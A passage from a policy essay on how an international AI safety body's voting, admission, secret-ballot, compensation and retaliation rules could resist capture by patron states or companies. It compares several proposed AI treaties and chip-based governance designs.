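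An AI body could similarly withhold shared computing capacity or research grants. That would punish a state that values those benefits, but it wouldn't stop a captured member from voting. A patron that sells chips could also easily replace what the member had lost.

### Who may join, and when they may vote

The best entry conditions are easy for a committed member to meet but hard for a state that a patron has recruited. A promise to accept inspections is a weak condition, because a state with no data centres gives up nothing by making it. A recruited state would find it harder to run a national office that can report incidents and assess a technical file. The body could also forbid members to let others pay their dues, but a patron could increase its aid by the same amount.

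A waiting period before new members can vote would stop people from joining for a single vote. Updegrove considered six months for ISO committees but noted that this would exclude people who learn of a standard late and have a genuine interest in it. Six months would have kept most of the OOXML latecomers out of the 2007 vote but would have done little to stop Japan's whaling campaign, which lasted for years. Two years would be safer for an AI body, although a patron willing to plan that far ahead could still recruit members in time to vote.

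Another reader of Updegrove's blog suggested limiting growth to 25% a year. In the 20-member body, that would admit five states in the first year and six in the next, so a patron would need two years to add ten. Updegrove thought such limits could entrench the existing members. The limits might also let a patron keep other states out by filling the queue with its friends.

Existing members could instead vote on each applicant. If admission required a two-thirds majority, a patron would need the votes of 14 of the 20 members to bring in its first recruit. But seven members could keep out a state that would vote against the patron. In the early years of the UN, rival powers blocked each other's candidates until a 1955 deal admitted 16 countries at once. Automatic admission under published conditions, with a waiting period before new members can vote, seems less open to this abuse.

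### Recusal, suspension and notice

Recusal, which bars a member with a direct interest from voting, works best when the interest is narrow and easy to check. A state whose own company faces inspection should clearly stand aside. The other 19 members would then need 13 votes to order the inspection, so the company could avoid it only if seven other governments refused.

Extending recusal to every state that depends on the company, in order to prevent capture, can make an inspection easier to block. If six dependent members stood aside, the remaining 14 would need ten votes to approve the inspection, so five refusals would stop it. Members would also end up disputing which states count as dependent. It would be better to require members to publish their contracts with the company and let them vote.

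Letting two thirds of the other members suspend a state would be much safer than requiring unanimity, but a patron with 13 votes could then use suspension to silence honest opponents. The treaty could reduce this danger by allowing suspension only for specific breaches, such as refusing inspectors, and only after the body's staff or a court has found that a breach occurred. A suspended member should lose its vote but remain bound by the rules. Otherwise, a developer might welcome its home state's suspension as a way to escape them.

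Notice periods for withdrawal need to be longer than the activities they protect against. The whaling treaty's six-month period could be long enough to finish a large training run. An AI body might require 12 months' notice, continue inspections during that time, and bar the departing state from hosting any run that would need approval. No clause can force a powerful government to stay, but a state that breaks its notice obligations gives the others a clear reason to respond.

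### Who would be left out

Critics object that selective entry would turn the body into a club. Poorer countries could suffer from a dangerous model without having a vote on it, and a state that failed the entry conditions could host the data centre that most needs inspecting. A body that excluded such states would have less legitimacy and know less about the risk.

The best approach is to let any state accept the rules at once and gain a vote later. New members could have inspections, incident warnings and a right to speak from the first day, and wait only for the vote. Some governments would refuse to be bound by decisions they had no vote on, as powerful states usually do. The body could shorten the wait for a country that already hosts large data centres, because its reason for joining is clear and its absence would be damaging.

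The founders could also try to include nearly every country from the start. The chemical weapons body has 193 members, so a patron has almost no countries left to recruit. An AI body with 20 members and open admission would leave more than 170 states outside, including most of the small ones whose votes are likely to be cheapest. Wide membership also has drawbacks, since a patron would find more willing sponsors and more members that a single announcement could frighten. But the number of votes the patron needed would stay nearly fixed.

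## Secret ballots, compensation and joint retaliation for a member under pressure

Voting thresholds and entry rules determine how many governments a patron has to capture. A body can also make each government harder to capture by keeping its vote secret, compensating it for losses or threatening to retaliate against the patron.

### Votes that a patron can't see

A patron that can't see how a government votes can't safely pay for its vote, because the government can take the money and vote as it likes. Threats have the same weakness. The chip supplier in the inspection case would have to decide whether to release the chips without knowing how the government had voted.

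Some of the best evidence comes from national elections in Chile, where landlords could usually tell how their workers voted until a reform in 1958. The economists Jean-Marie Baland and James Robinson found that right-wing parties did much better where more people depended on landlords. This advantage disappeared once the secret ballot stopped landlords from checking votes, even though the workers still needed their jobs.

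International bodies mostly use secret ballots to choose people or fill seats. The IAEA's Board uses them to choose its Director General, and the UN General Assembly uses them to elect members of the Security Council and the Human Rights Council. In April 2022, 24 governments voted openly against suspending Russia from the Human Rights Council. When Russia tried to return in October 2023, 83 governments voted for it in secret, though it still lost. Some governments probably supported Russia only because Western donors couldn't see them do it, although the two votes were on different questions and 18 months apart.

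Secret ballots don't prevent all vote buying. The International Olympic Committee chooses host cities by secret ballot, and in 1999 it expelled six members over gifts from Salt Lake City's bid committee.

Japan wanted secret ballots at the whaling commission, but members rejected the idea in 2006 by 33 votes to 30. Secret ballots would have made it harder for Japan to check that it got any votes it had bought, but they would also have hidden its allies' votes from anti-whaling governments and from campaigners who might organise a tourist boycott. Japan may have thought that retaliation against its allies was a bigger risk than allies breaking their promises.

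### When the patron pays for the result

Even if the ballot is secret, a patron can see whether the body ordered an inspection, and it can tie its threat to that. Suppose it tells a government that the chips won't arrive if the inspection goes ahead. The government's vote now affects its chips only if that vote settles the matter, which has probability q. In the earlier notation, it gives in when

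q × p × L > q × V + S

Voters at home can't see the vote either, so S, the value of their approval, falls to about zero. The two q's then cancel, and the government gives in when p × L is greater than V. The expected cost of the threat now has to exceed $40 million, the value the government puts on the inspection, whereas in an open vote anything above $5 million was enough to sway a government that thought its vote wouldn't matter. The government in the example expected to lose $60 million, so it would still give in. Secrecy therefore protects against small threats, but a patron with enough leverage can overcome it. In Dal Bó's model, too, a patron that sees only the result has to pay full price.

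A secret ballot doesn't protect against blocking under a unanimity rule. If the order passes, every member must have voted for it, so the patron knows that the one government it threatened defied it. Secrecy helps a little more against forcing, because a result of 19 to one doesn't identify the objector, but diplomats can often guess from the debate. Under consensus there is no ballot, so a government has to object openly.

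A patron can also pay a government to stay away from a vote, and can easily check that it did. In the inspection case, the order needed votes from 14 of the 20 members and had exactly 14 supporters, so one absence would have defeated it. If the rule had been two thirds of the votes cast, the order would still have passed, by 13 votes to six.

The main drawback of secret ballots is that parliaments and voters can't hold a government to account for its vote. A captured government could support inspections in public and vote against them in secret. If it could prove its vote to a parliamentary committee, it could show the same proof to its patron. Publishing the votes after two years would let voters judge them eventually, but a patient patron could also wait until then to reward or punish the government. The loss of accountability matters less when members elect an official than when they decide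 whether to shut down a training run.

### China's pressure on Lithuania

In 2021 Lithuania allowed Taiwan to open an office in Vilnius under the name "Taiwanese" instead of the usual "Taipei". China considered this a step towards recognising Taiwan as a state and recalled its ambassador. In early December, Lithuanian exporters found that their country had disappeared from China's customs system.

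China bought only about 1% of Lithuania's exports, so boycotting Lithuanian goods would have done little damage by itself. But according to ECFR's *Tough trade*, China also blocked trade between Lithuania and other EU countries by pressing multinational companies to stop using Lithuanian parts. China denied this. In January 2022 the German-Baltic chamber of commerce warned the Lithuanian government that German-owned factories might have to close unless it repaired relations with China. Some of the pressure on Lithuania therefore came through companies from a friendly country.

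China wanted Lithuania to reverse a decision for fear of what China could withhold, although it was a national decision rather than a vote in an international body. The office kept its name at the height of the dispute, and money probably helped. The European Commission approved a €130 million Lithuanian loan scheme for the affected companies, and Taiwan promised a $200 million investment fund and $1 billion in credit. But Taiwan had its own interest in Lithuania's decision, and a government that relies on one outsider to resist another may just be changing patrons. Help from a common fund avoids this problem.

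### When a common fund is worth its cost

Suppose 14 governments support the inspection and each values it at $40 million. The patron threatens one of them with the loss of $200 million in chips, and there is a 30% chance that it will carry out the threat. If the 14 promise to cover the whole loss and split it equally, they should expect to pay $60 million, or about $4 million each. If the patron carries out the threat, they pay about $14 million each, which is still much less than the $40 million the inspection is worth to each of them.

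They could promise even less. The threatened government gives in because its expected loss of $60 million exceeds the $45 million it gains by voting as it believes. Covering a third of the loss would cut it to $40 million, which is low enough for the government to vote as it believes, at an expected cost to them of $20 million.

A fund becomes less attractive as the patron threatens more governments. Full compensation for nine of the 14 would cost an expected $540 million, just below the value of the inspection. For ten, the expected cost would be $600 million, and the supporters would do better to give up this inspection, though they might still pay to discourage the next threat. But if the patron threatened nine governments and carried out every threat, the bill would be $1.8 billion, and a government would have to trust the others to pay.

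Compensation funds work better against threats than against bribes. A threatened government needs money only if the patron carries out the threat, but a fund that matched bribes would have to pay up front, and every member would have a reason to claim that it had been offered a bribe.

A government may also struggle to prove that its loss was a punishment. The International Energy Agency's oil-sharing rules don't require such proof. Oil importers founded the agency in 1974, the year after Arab producers cut off oil to the United States and the Netherlands over their support for Israel. Members agreed to hold emergency stocks and to share oil if supplies fell by 7%. The agency's staff determine whether supplies have fallen that far, and sharing follows unless members vote to stop it. An AI body could similarly help any member whose chip deliveries fell sharply in the year after a vote.

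The EU is planning its own fund. *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, a November 2026 paper from the trade policy research group GTPO, says the Commission had announced a "solidarity mechanism", due in December, for members facing coercion or trade retaliation. According to a Bloomberg report cited in Chen (2026), *EU is reportedly developing 'solidarity instrument' amid trade differences with China*, it would need money while governments were already arguing over the next long-term budget. If approving that money requires unanimity, a patron could block the fund through a single government before any member needed it.

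### Pooled chips and guaranteed access to models

Money is less useful to a member that can't buy advanced chips from anyone else, so the other members could lend it computing capacity instead. At $40,000 a chip, a $200 million order is 5,000 chips. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the G7 countries other than the United States had AI computing stock equivalent to 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips in October 2025, compared with 1,079,000 for the United States. Replacing the order would have taken about 6% of the non-American stock. It would take at most 5% of one of the five "gigafactories" that the EU plans for 2027, each with more than 100,000 chips.

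The pool would still depend on the suppliers it was meant to protect against. An export licence could forbid members to lend chips to one another, and the pool would become outdated if the supplier stopped selling. Abecassis and colleagues want a partnership to avoid relying on computing capacity that foreign companies own or that is located in non-member states. They argue that renting such capacity may be a reasonable start but creates serious vulnerabilities over time.

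They propose that countries other than the United States and China go further and build a frontier model together, which would guarantee every partner access. They project that a leading computing cluster will cost $10.8 billion in 2027 and $20.6 billion in 2028. The 2027 cluster would cost each of 20 members $540 million, more than 13 times what each government in the example would pay for an inspection. Protecting votes can't justify that expense, but it could be a useful side effect if the members wanted the model anyway. The safety body itself shouldn't build the model, because it would then have to inspect its own training runs. Running an open-weight model on the pooled chips would guarantee access for less money, though the model might be some months behind the frontier.

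### How the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument works

Compensation reduces the harm from a threat, while joint retaliation aims to make the patron regret it. The Commission proposed a law for this in December 2021, within days of the trouble at Chinese customs, although work on it had begun earlier and American pressure was also a reason for it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023) defines coercion as applying or threatening measures that affect trade or investment in order to change a decision by the EU or a member state. It then sets out these steps:

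1. The Commission examines the case, normally for no more than four months.
2. If it concludes that there is coercion, it asks the Council to make a formal finding. The Council decides by qualified majority, normally within eight to ten weeks.
3. The Commission tells the other country to stop and offers talks, which can include mediation or a court case.
4. If talks fail and acting is in the EU's interest, the Commission drafts countermeasures, such as tariffs or limits on investment. A committee of member states votes on them.
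5. The countermeasures normally start within three months, which gives the other country a last chance to back down.

At the fourth step, a qualified majority in favour lets the Commission go ahead. If there is no qualified majority either way, the Commission can't adopt the measures at that stage but can take them to an appeal committee. There, only a qualified majority against the measures stops the Commission, though under the regulation it should avoid opposing the predominant view among governments. The German Marshall Fund's *The EU's Anti Coercion Instrument* points out that sanctions, by contrast, need every member's approval.

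The definition covers pressure over "an expression of a position", so it would presumably cover a threat to an EU member over its vote in an AI body. It doesn't cover promises. It also applies only to acts attributable to a foreign state, so it wouldn't cover a company that delayed a model on its own initiative.

The procedure is slow, taking about 15 months if the normal limits are used in full. That includes up to six months after the Council's finding for the Commission to assess whether countermeasures are justified.

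### The debates over the United States and China

European governments have discussed using the instrument mainly against their two largest trading partners outside Europe. In late 2025, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, linked lower American tariffs on steel and aluminium to changes in the EU's digital rules. In *US Coercion and EU Responses*, Schild considers this coercion and discusses the instrument as a possible reply. A patron of AI developers might make a similar demand, since the EU rules apply mostly to American technology companies.

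In January 2026 President Trump threatened tariffs of up to 25% on European countries that supported Denmark over Greenland. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, called for the EU to use its Anti-Coercion Instrument, and Trump withdrew the threat at Davos (The Perspective, 2026). The prospect of retaliation may have contributed to his decision, but markets had also fallen and NATO was negotiating with Trump over Greenland, so the episode is weak evidence of deterrence.

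On 9 October the EU and China agreed to cap imports of Chinese hybrid cars, and a week later EU leaders asked for new trade tools. One idea was a "kill switch" for imposing tariffs or quotas quickly, but Eyal's *Why a ‘killer switch’ to tackle Europe’s trade issues with China* (2026) found no consensus on what it would mean in practice. China threatened to retaliate (Euronews, *China threatens retaliation as EU mulls trade “kill-switch”*, 2026). The Commission was due to present the switch on 9 December as part of a larger package (Euronews, *What's in the EU's new China trade package*, 2026).

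Zurstrassen and Schaupp (2026), in *Europe needs new trade tools*, argue that the EU has a powerful tool against coercion but lacks the political agreement to use it. A new tool would have the same problem if the same governments had to agree to use it.

### Can dependent members block the protection?

The Council's finding needs the usual qualified majority, including at least 15 states, so a patron can block protection for one member by influencing other members. GTPO counted 27 publicly documented episodes of economic coercion against EU members since 2016. The broadest affected seven states, less than half the number needed for a finding. Twelve members don't appear in the data, so even if all the targeted states voted together, they would only just reach 15.

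A majority for a finding of coercion against China could be hard to get, even though states can support one without being targets themselves. Only ten governments voted for the 2024 duties on Chinese electric cars, which passed only because of the reverse rule. The same votes on a finding of coercion would have left the targeted member without protection. Some governments that wouldn't support duties might support a finding, since it imposes no penalty. But GTPO argues that fear of later retaliation still influences the vote. The German factories in Lithuania show how this could happen, because a government whose companies are under pressure has a reason to want the target to give in.

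GTPO proposes that the Commission make the finding of coercion and that governments keep control of the countermeasures. Published indicators would also oblige the Commission to open an examination. The Commission's original proposal had also left the finding to the Commission, but governments insisted on making it themselves. A Council of the EU (2023) document records an agreement that this arrangement sets no precedent for other trade laws. Governments had a fair reason to want control, since accusing a major power of coercion is a foreign-policy decision with its own consequences. But if governments control the finding, a dependent majority can leave a member unprotected by declining to make it, without voting on retaliation.

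In the 20-member AI body, a finding that needed 14 votes would be as hard for a patron to block as the inspection itself. Blocking would be far harder if the staff's finding stood unless 14 members rejected it, as is also true for inspections. If the patron is a member, it should have no vote on the finding.

Countermeasures are harder to agree on because they cost members money. *EU Anti-Coercion Trade Governance* (Wolf, 2026) uses simulations to show that EU measures could deter countries such as China if they hit economic weak points, preferably in coordination with close trading partners. It also recommends compensating the companies and member states that suffer most. *Antitvångsinstrumentet* (Horn) warns that the effects are hard to predict and would fall more heavily on some members than others. The states with the most leverage might be the least willing to use it unless they are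 compensated.

A wider group would have more leverage. The EU and the members of the Trans-Pacific trade agreement together account for 30% of world trade and more than half of US trade (Emerson 2026, *A ‘Middle Power Coalition’ and Why This Has Become a Global Necessity*). Emerson suggests that even discussing joint retaliation could restrain the United States or China. In AI, a few smaller countries also control goods that chipmakers can't easily replace, such as the machines the Dutch company ASML makes for lithography, the process of printing circuits onto chips.

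But using such leverage can destroy it. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) describes how South Korea developed its own suppliers after Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to it in 2019. A patron might reasonably doubt that the Netherlands would risk one of its most valuable industries to protect another country's vote on one inspection. Threatening to suspend a smaller trade benefit that the members had agreed on in advance would probably be more credible.

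## Decision rules in the AI bodies proposed so far

Neither the Call for Control nor the Paris Declaration sets voting rules for a new AI body. Forethought designed its Intelsat-style voting shares for a project that would build AI. A few other designs are detailed enough to show who could block a decision, who could force one, what would apply if members made no decision, and what would happen to a member under pressure from a patron.

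### A council of the United States and China

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The draft would give almost every important decision to an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The Council would set policy, adopt the budget, appoint the Director-General who runs the technical staff, and approve "challenge" inspections of suspected sites. Both governments would have to agree to each of these decisions, and either could veto any decision by the staff.

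An outsider would struggle to capture either government through trade. Both countries have their own AI developers and enormous home markets, so no third country could threaten them with a serious loss. They could hurt each other more, but each would expect the other to retaliate. A domestic company is most likely to capture either government, since it would need to persuade only its own.

The two governments may also block decisions for their own reasons. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) describes a plausible future in which one of them is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, while the other is doubtful enough to hesitate. If decisions required consensus, the hesitant government would decide how far any new restriction went.

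If the two governments disagree, the existing rules stay in force, including the ban on the largest training runs, but an inspection cannot go ahead. MIRI's researchers modelled their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed its default, so an inspection needs the consent of both governments, even when the site belongs to one of them. The inspected state must also approve the inspectors, so China would have to consent twice to an inspection of a hidden Chinese data centre.

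The draft depends less on these inspections than the chemical weapons body would. Large groups of AI chips would have to be in declared data centres under constant monitoring, and the staff would have to pass everything they learned to both governments. Each government would also keep using its own satellites and spies. If American intelligence found a hidden site and China refused an inspection, the United States would probably treat the refusal as strong evidence of a violation.

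Any party with credible evidence that somebody was developing superintelligence could take "Protective Actions" without a vote, including cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes. These are meant as a last resort, and the other parties would promise not to retaliate. The Council would review each action afterwards, but it could condemn one only by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself. Protective Actions are the draft's most powerful way to force an outcome, and few states have the means to take them.

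### What the Director-General could do in thirty days

If waiting for the Council to agree would pose a security risk, the Director-General could immediately change the limits on training runs, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of forbidden research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it.

That might be long enough to interrupt a dangerous run, but a developer with one friendly government could wait and start again. The protection may be even shorter, because each Council member has a general veto over staff decisions and the draft doesn't exempt emergency changes from it. A safer rule would keep the change in force until both governments agreed to end it, although a mistaken Director-General could then do more harm.

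The head of the staff would have better protection than José Bustani had at the chemical weapons body. Both governments would have to consent to a dismissal, so the United States couldn't arrange one by winning over other members. But either government could refuse the head a second four-year term. Only Council members would pay regular dues, and either government could block a new budget. The draft has no rule that would keep the old budget in force if that happened.

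### States without a vote

The other parties could ask for inspections, suggest amendments and attend some discussions if the Council invited them, but they would have no vote. The two Council members could amend the agreement without the others' consent. MIRI's researchers argue that a small council can respond faster and that no agreement would work without the two leading AI powers.

The arrangement also helps prevent capture, because a patron gains nothing in the Council by pressuring a state that has no vote there. But it would make those states more dependent on the two Council members. A training run above 10²² FLOP anywhere in the world, which 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips could complete in about a week, would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector. The staff would have to approve every transfer of AI chips, even between two other countries, and either Council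 member could veto the approval.

Suppose a Kenyan university wanted to train a medical model of that size. Either China or the United States could delay approval until Kenya changed its vote at the UN. Kenya would have little chance of escaping this pressure by leaving, because it would have to give 12 months' notice and then hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and the remaining parties would deny it new chips. The draft would thus give the world's two strongest patrons more leverage over votes in other organisations.

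MIRI expects that the Council might admit other powerful states. Each would gain a veto if the consensus rule remained, so a new member that relied on others for its chips would become the easiest to pressure into blocking a decision.

### A council of 15 with no vetoes

A related draft, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has much of the same text but very different voting rules. It is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The draft's Executive Council would have 15 members with one vote each. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would always have seats but no vetoes, and the other ten members would serve two-year terms.

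If all 15 members voted, eight could order an inspection or approve a technical change, and eight could block either. Appointing or dismissing the Director-General would take ten votes, so six members could block it. The ten elected members could outvote the permanent five on every question. A patron would probably concentrate on the elected members, since many would be smaller and more dependent. It might use aid to influence them, as the rise in American aid to elected members of the Security Council suggests. Their votes would be worth even more here than on the Security Council because no permanent member would have a veto.

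The Council would need ten votes to exempt a particular activity from the training cap, but only eight to approve a proposal from the Director-General to raise the cap for everybody. A developer that couldn't get an exemption might therefore have more success seeking a higher cap for everybody. Requiring ten votes for any loosening of the cap would remove this difference.

The two drafts have opposite defaults for when reviewers don't respond. Under the Council of two, a medium-sized training run can't start until both inspectors approve it, whereas under the Council of 15, a run may start if the agency hasn't responded within 30 days. The agency can extend its review any number of times, but it has to give notice each time. A patron of developers might find it easier to keep the agency too short of staff to respond in time than to win eight votes.

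Changing the voting rules would be very hard because *Article XIV* of the same treaty requires every party to accept an amendment. If the Council recommends one, silence for 90 days counts as consent, but a single rejection still defeats it. If each of 100 parties had a 5% chance of capture, the chance that at least one would reject an amendment would be over 99%. This requirement would protect the rules from a patron who wanted to rewrite them, but it would make mistakes such as the gap between eight and ten votes very hard to correct.

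Washington and Beijing would probably not accept a council that could outvote them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) compares proposals for an international AI agency or monopoly with early plans to control atomic energy, and finds that they face some of the same obstacles. One of these was the veto. In 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, proposed that no government should be able to veto punishment for breaking the atomic rules. The Soviet Union expected most members to side with the United States, so it refused to give up its veto, and the plan failed. The Council of two avoids this problem by letting each superpower block the other.

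### A coalition of middle powers

Smaller countries could also start an agreement without either superpower. Conjecture and ControlAI, two organisations that campaign on AI safety, have proposed one that would take effect once its members had at least 20% of both the world's economic output and its population. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and limit imports of AI services from them. If a state outside the agreement pursued more dangerous research, members would jointly escalate from tighter export controls to sanctions, embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they could claim a right to use force in self-defence.

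The EU and India would roughly meet both conditions on their own. The EU has less than 6% of the world's population, so without India it would need about six other very populous countries, such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil, Bangladesh and the Philippines. A superpower trying to stop the coalition from starting might therefore concentrate on India. The 20% conditions also measure leverage poorly, because an average-sized economy that makes chip equipment can withhold much more from an AI developer than a larger one that doesn't.

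Fixed penalties, which all members apply at once, would save the coalition from arguing about each new sanction. But someone still has to decide whether a state has crossed a red line, and the proposal's published summary gives no voting rule for this. If the decision needed unanimity, a superpower could block every penalty by pressuring the member most dependent on it to vote no. If a majority or an independent staff decided, that member couldn't block the penalties, but the superpower would pressure it not to apply them.

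A superpower can choose which members to punish, even though acting together is supposed to spread the retaliation among them. It might ignore the largest members and threaten one small state that depends on it for weapons and chips and sells it most of its exports. That state would know that its own trade added little to the coalition's pressure. It might keep the penalties on paper but stop checking shipments, and traders could then send restricted goods through its ports. The 2025 shipping vote suggests that small states would take such threats seriously even as members of a large group.

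One of the people behind the proposal has acknowledged that its first version didn't address this kind of pressure, and has suggested heavy penalties for members that defect. In the earlier example, a government expected to lose $60 million by defying its patron and valued standing firm at $45 million. A coalition penalty with an expected cost of more than $15 million would stop it from defecting. Compensation could do the same and would also make dependent states more willing to join. Heavy penalties might discourage those states from joining, leaving the coalition with only the members that were least likely to defect anyway.

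In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht credits the proposal with honesty about the measures it would require, including threats to sabotage an ally's digital infrastructure. But Leicht sees no way the US government would let another country dictate its AI policy. This seems right for the near future, given how firmly Washington has rejected international control. The proposal's supporters would reply that fear of superintelligence could make middle powers accept far larger losses than they do today. They also concede that economic pressure may fail once a superpower believes it is close to a decisive lead.

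### Voting rules built into chips

A state can ignore a vote it has lost, but that would be harder if its own chips carried out the decision. In *Part III* of a study of "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe AI chips with an extra processor that controls which computations they can run. The chips might, for example, block the training of a model above a certain size unless it had passed safety tests. They would accept new rules only with the right cryptographic signatures, which the chips could count like votes.

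In the simplest version, a few major states or groups of states would be "approvers", and all of them would have to sign each new set of rules. Every set would expire after a fixed time, perhaps three months. If the approvers couldn't agree on a replacement, a majority could extend the old rules. Without an extension, the chips would lock.

A single approver could therefore block new rules but couldn't shut down the world's AI chips. With three approvers, any two could threaten to refuse an extension unless the third met their demands. Refusing would normally hurt them too, because their own chips would also lock. The threat becomes much more dangerous if one of them has secretly found a way round the controls on its own chips.

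Letting a single approver extend the old rules would remove this threat but make cheating easier. An approver could publicly sign stricter rules, secretly extend the old ones, and use them in a hidden data centre. Aarne and Petrie suggest storing each approver's signing key in a device that would not sign two conflicting sets of rules, though they leave the details to further research.

The alternative is to change the rules by *k* of *n* votes, for example 14 of 20. Aarne and Petrie warn that the other states could then combine against one. They could slow down a type of chip or model that mainly one country uses, perhaps because of a political quarrel or to make a leading developer share its technology. To prevent this, a state would need enough votes to block a change alone. Aarne and Petrie put that number at *n* − *k*, which is six in this example, but the state would actually need seven,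 because with six the other states would still have the 14 votes they need.

This danger is greater than in an ordinary body. Russia and China can refuse to recognise the restored sanctions on Iran, but a state whose chips had been slowed couldn't speed them up again by denying that the vote was valid. At the prices used earlier, forcing a decision through 14 of 20 members would cost a patron $525 million, which could be a bargain if the decision crippled a rival's largest data centres within days. Major states would therefore probably insist on being approvers. Some governments might still prefer *k* of *n*, because it would let the rest of the world restrain a state that was becoming too powerful.

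A group of smaller states could share one approver's signature, but the group would need its own voting rule. Suppose the 15 members of the 20-member body that are cheapest to capture shared a signature. If they decided by majority, a patron could withhold the signature by capturing eight of them for $180 million. If they needed unanimity, the patron could block new rules for the whole world by capturing one of them for $5 million.

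Aarne and Petrie also describe protections for members under pressure. Some chips might need a regular operating licence, which would let whoever issued it switch them off. If a licence from any one of several major states were enough, no single patron could disable a member's chips, though it could still hold back the next shipment. Another protection would be a permanent minimum of computing that no vote could take away, such as running small jobs or models already found safe. They think this minimum would be very hard to build into early versions.

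### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's proposal has gone further than the others because governments have signed a treaty. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, as The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* reports. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) also lists ten African and 12 Asian countries among the founders.

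Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)). By November the organisation had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to approve the agreement, through the standing committee of its parliament (EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026)). China was still preparing the organisation for full operation and inviting more countries to join.

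The text of the agreement does not appear to be public. The foreign ministry's account covers the organisation's purposes and its headquarters in Shanghai, but gives no rules on voting, budgets or admission. China's role as proposer and host doesn't determine what those rules are. China has a veto over the main decisions of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which it founded and hosts, but the Netherlands has no special vote in the chemical weapons body it hosts.

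The organisation's broad stated aims include safe development and wider access to AI technologies and services, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). The ministry mentions no inspections or limits on training. If the organisation gives members access to models or computing power, they will be safer receiving it under common rules than directly from China.

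Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan are among the founders, and a middle-power coalition without India might need all three to reach its population threshold. A country could join both bodies, but one that came to rely on Chinese AI might find it harder to penalize China.

### The designs compared

| Design | Who can block | Who can force | If members decide nothing | A member under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
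| MIRI's Council of two | The United States or China | Both together; any party able to take Protective Actions | Existing caps stay, but no challenge inspection takes place | The two are hard to press; the others have no vote and depend on both for training approvals and chip transfers |
| Council of 15 | Eight members, or six on appointments and exemptions | Eight members, or ten on appointments and exemptions | Existing caps stay; a medium-sized run may start after 30 days of silence | Elected members are exposed; the draft's voting rules give them no special protection |
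| Middle-power coalition | Depends on who decides that a state has crossed a red line | Depends on the same decision | Depends on the same decision | The coalition acts together, but a superpower can single out one member |
| Chips with named approvers | Any approver can block new rules; enough approvers can also block an extension | All approvers together | The chips lock unless enough approvers extend the old rules | A choice of licence issuers protects installed chips but not new shipments |
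| Chips with *k* of *n* votes | Holders of *n* − *k* + 1 votes | Holders of *k* votes | The chips lock or fall back to a permanent minimum, unless there is a way to extend the old rules | A majority large enough to change the rules can target one state |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
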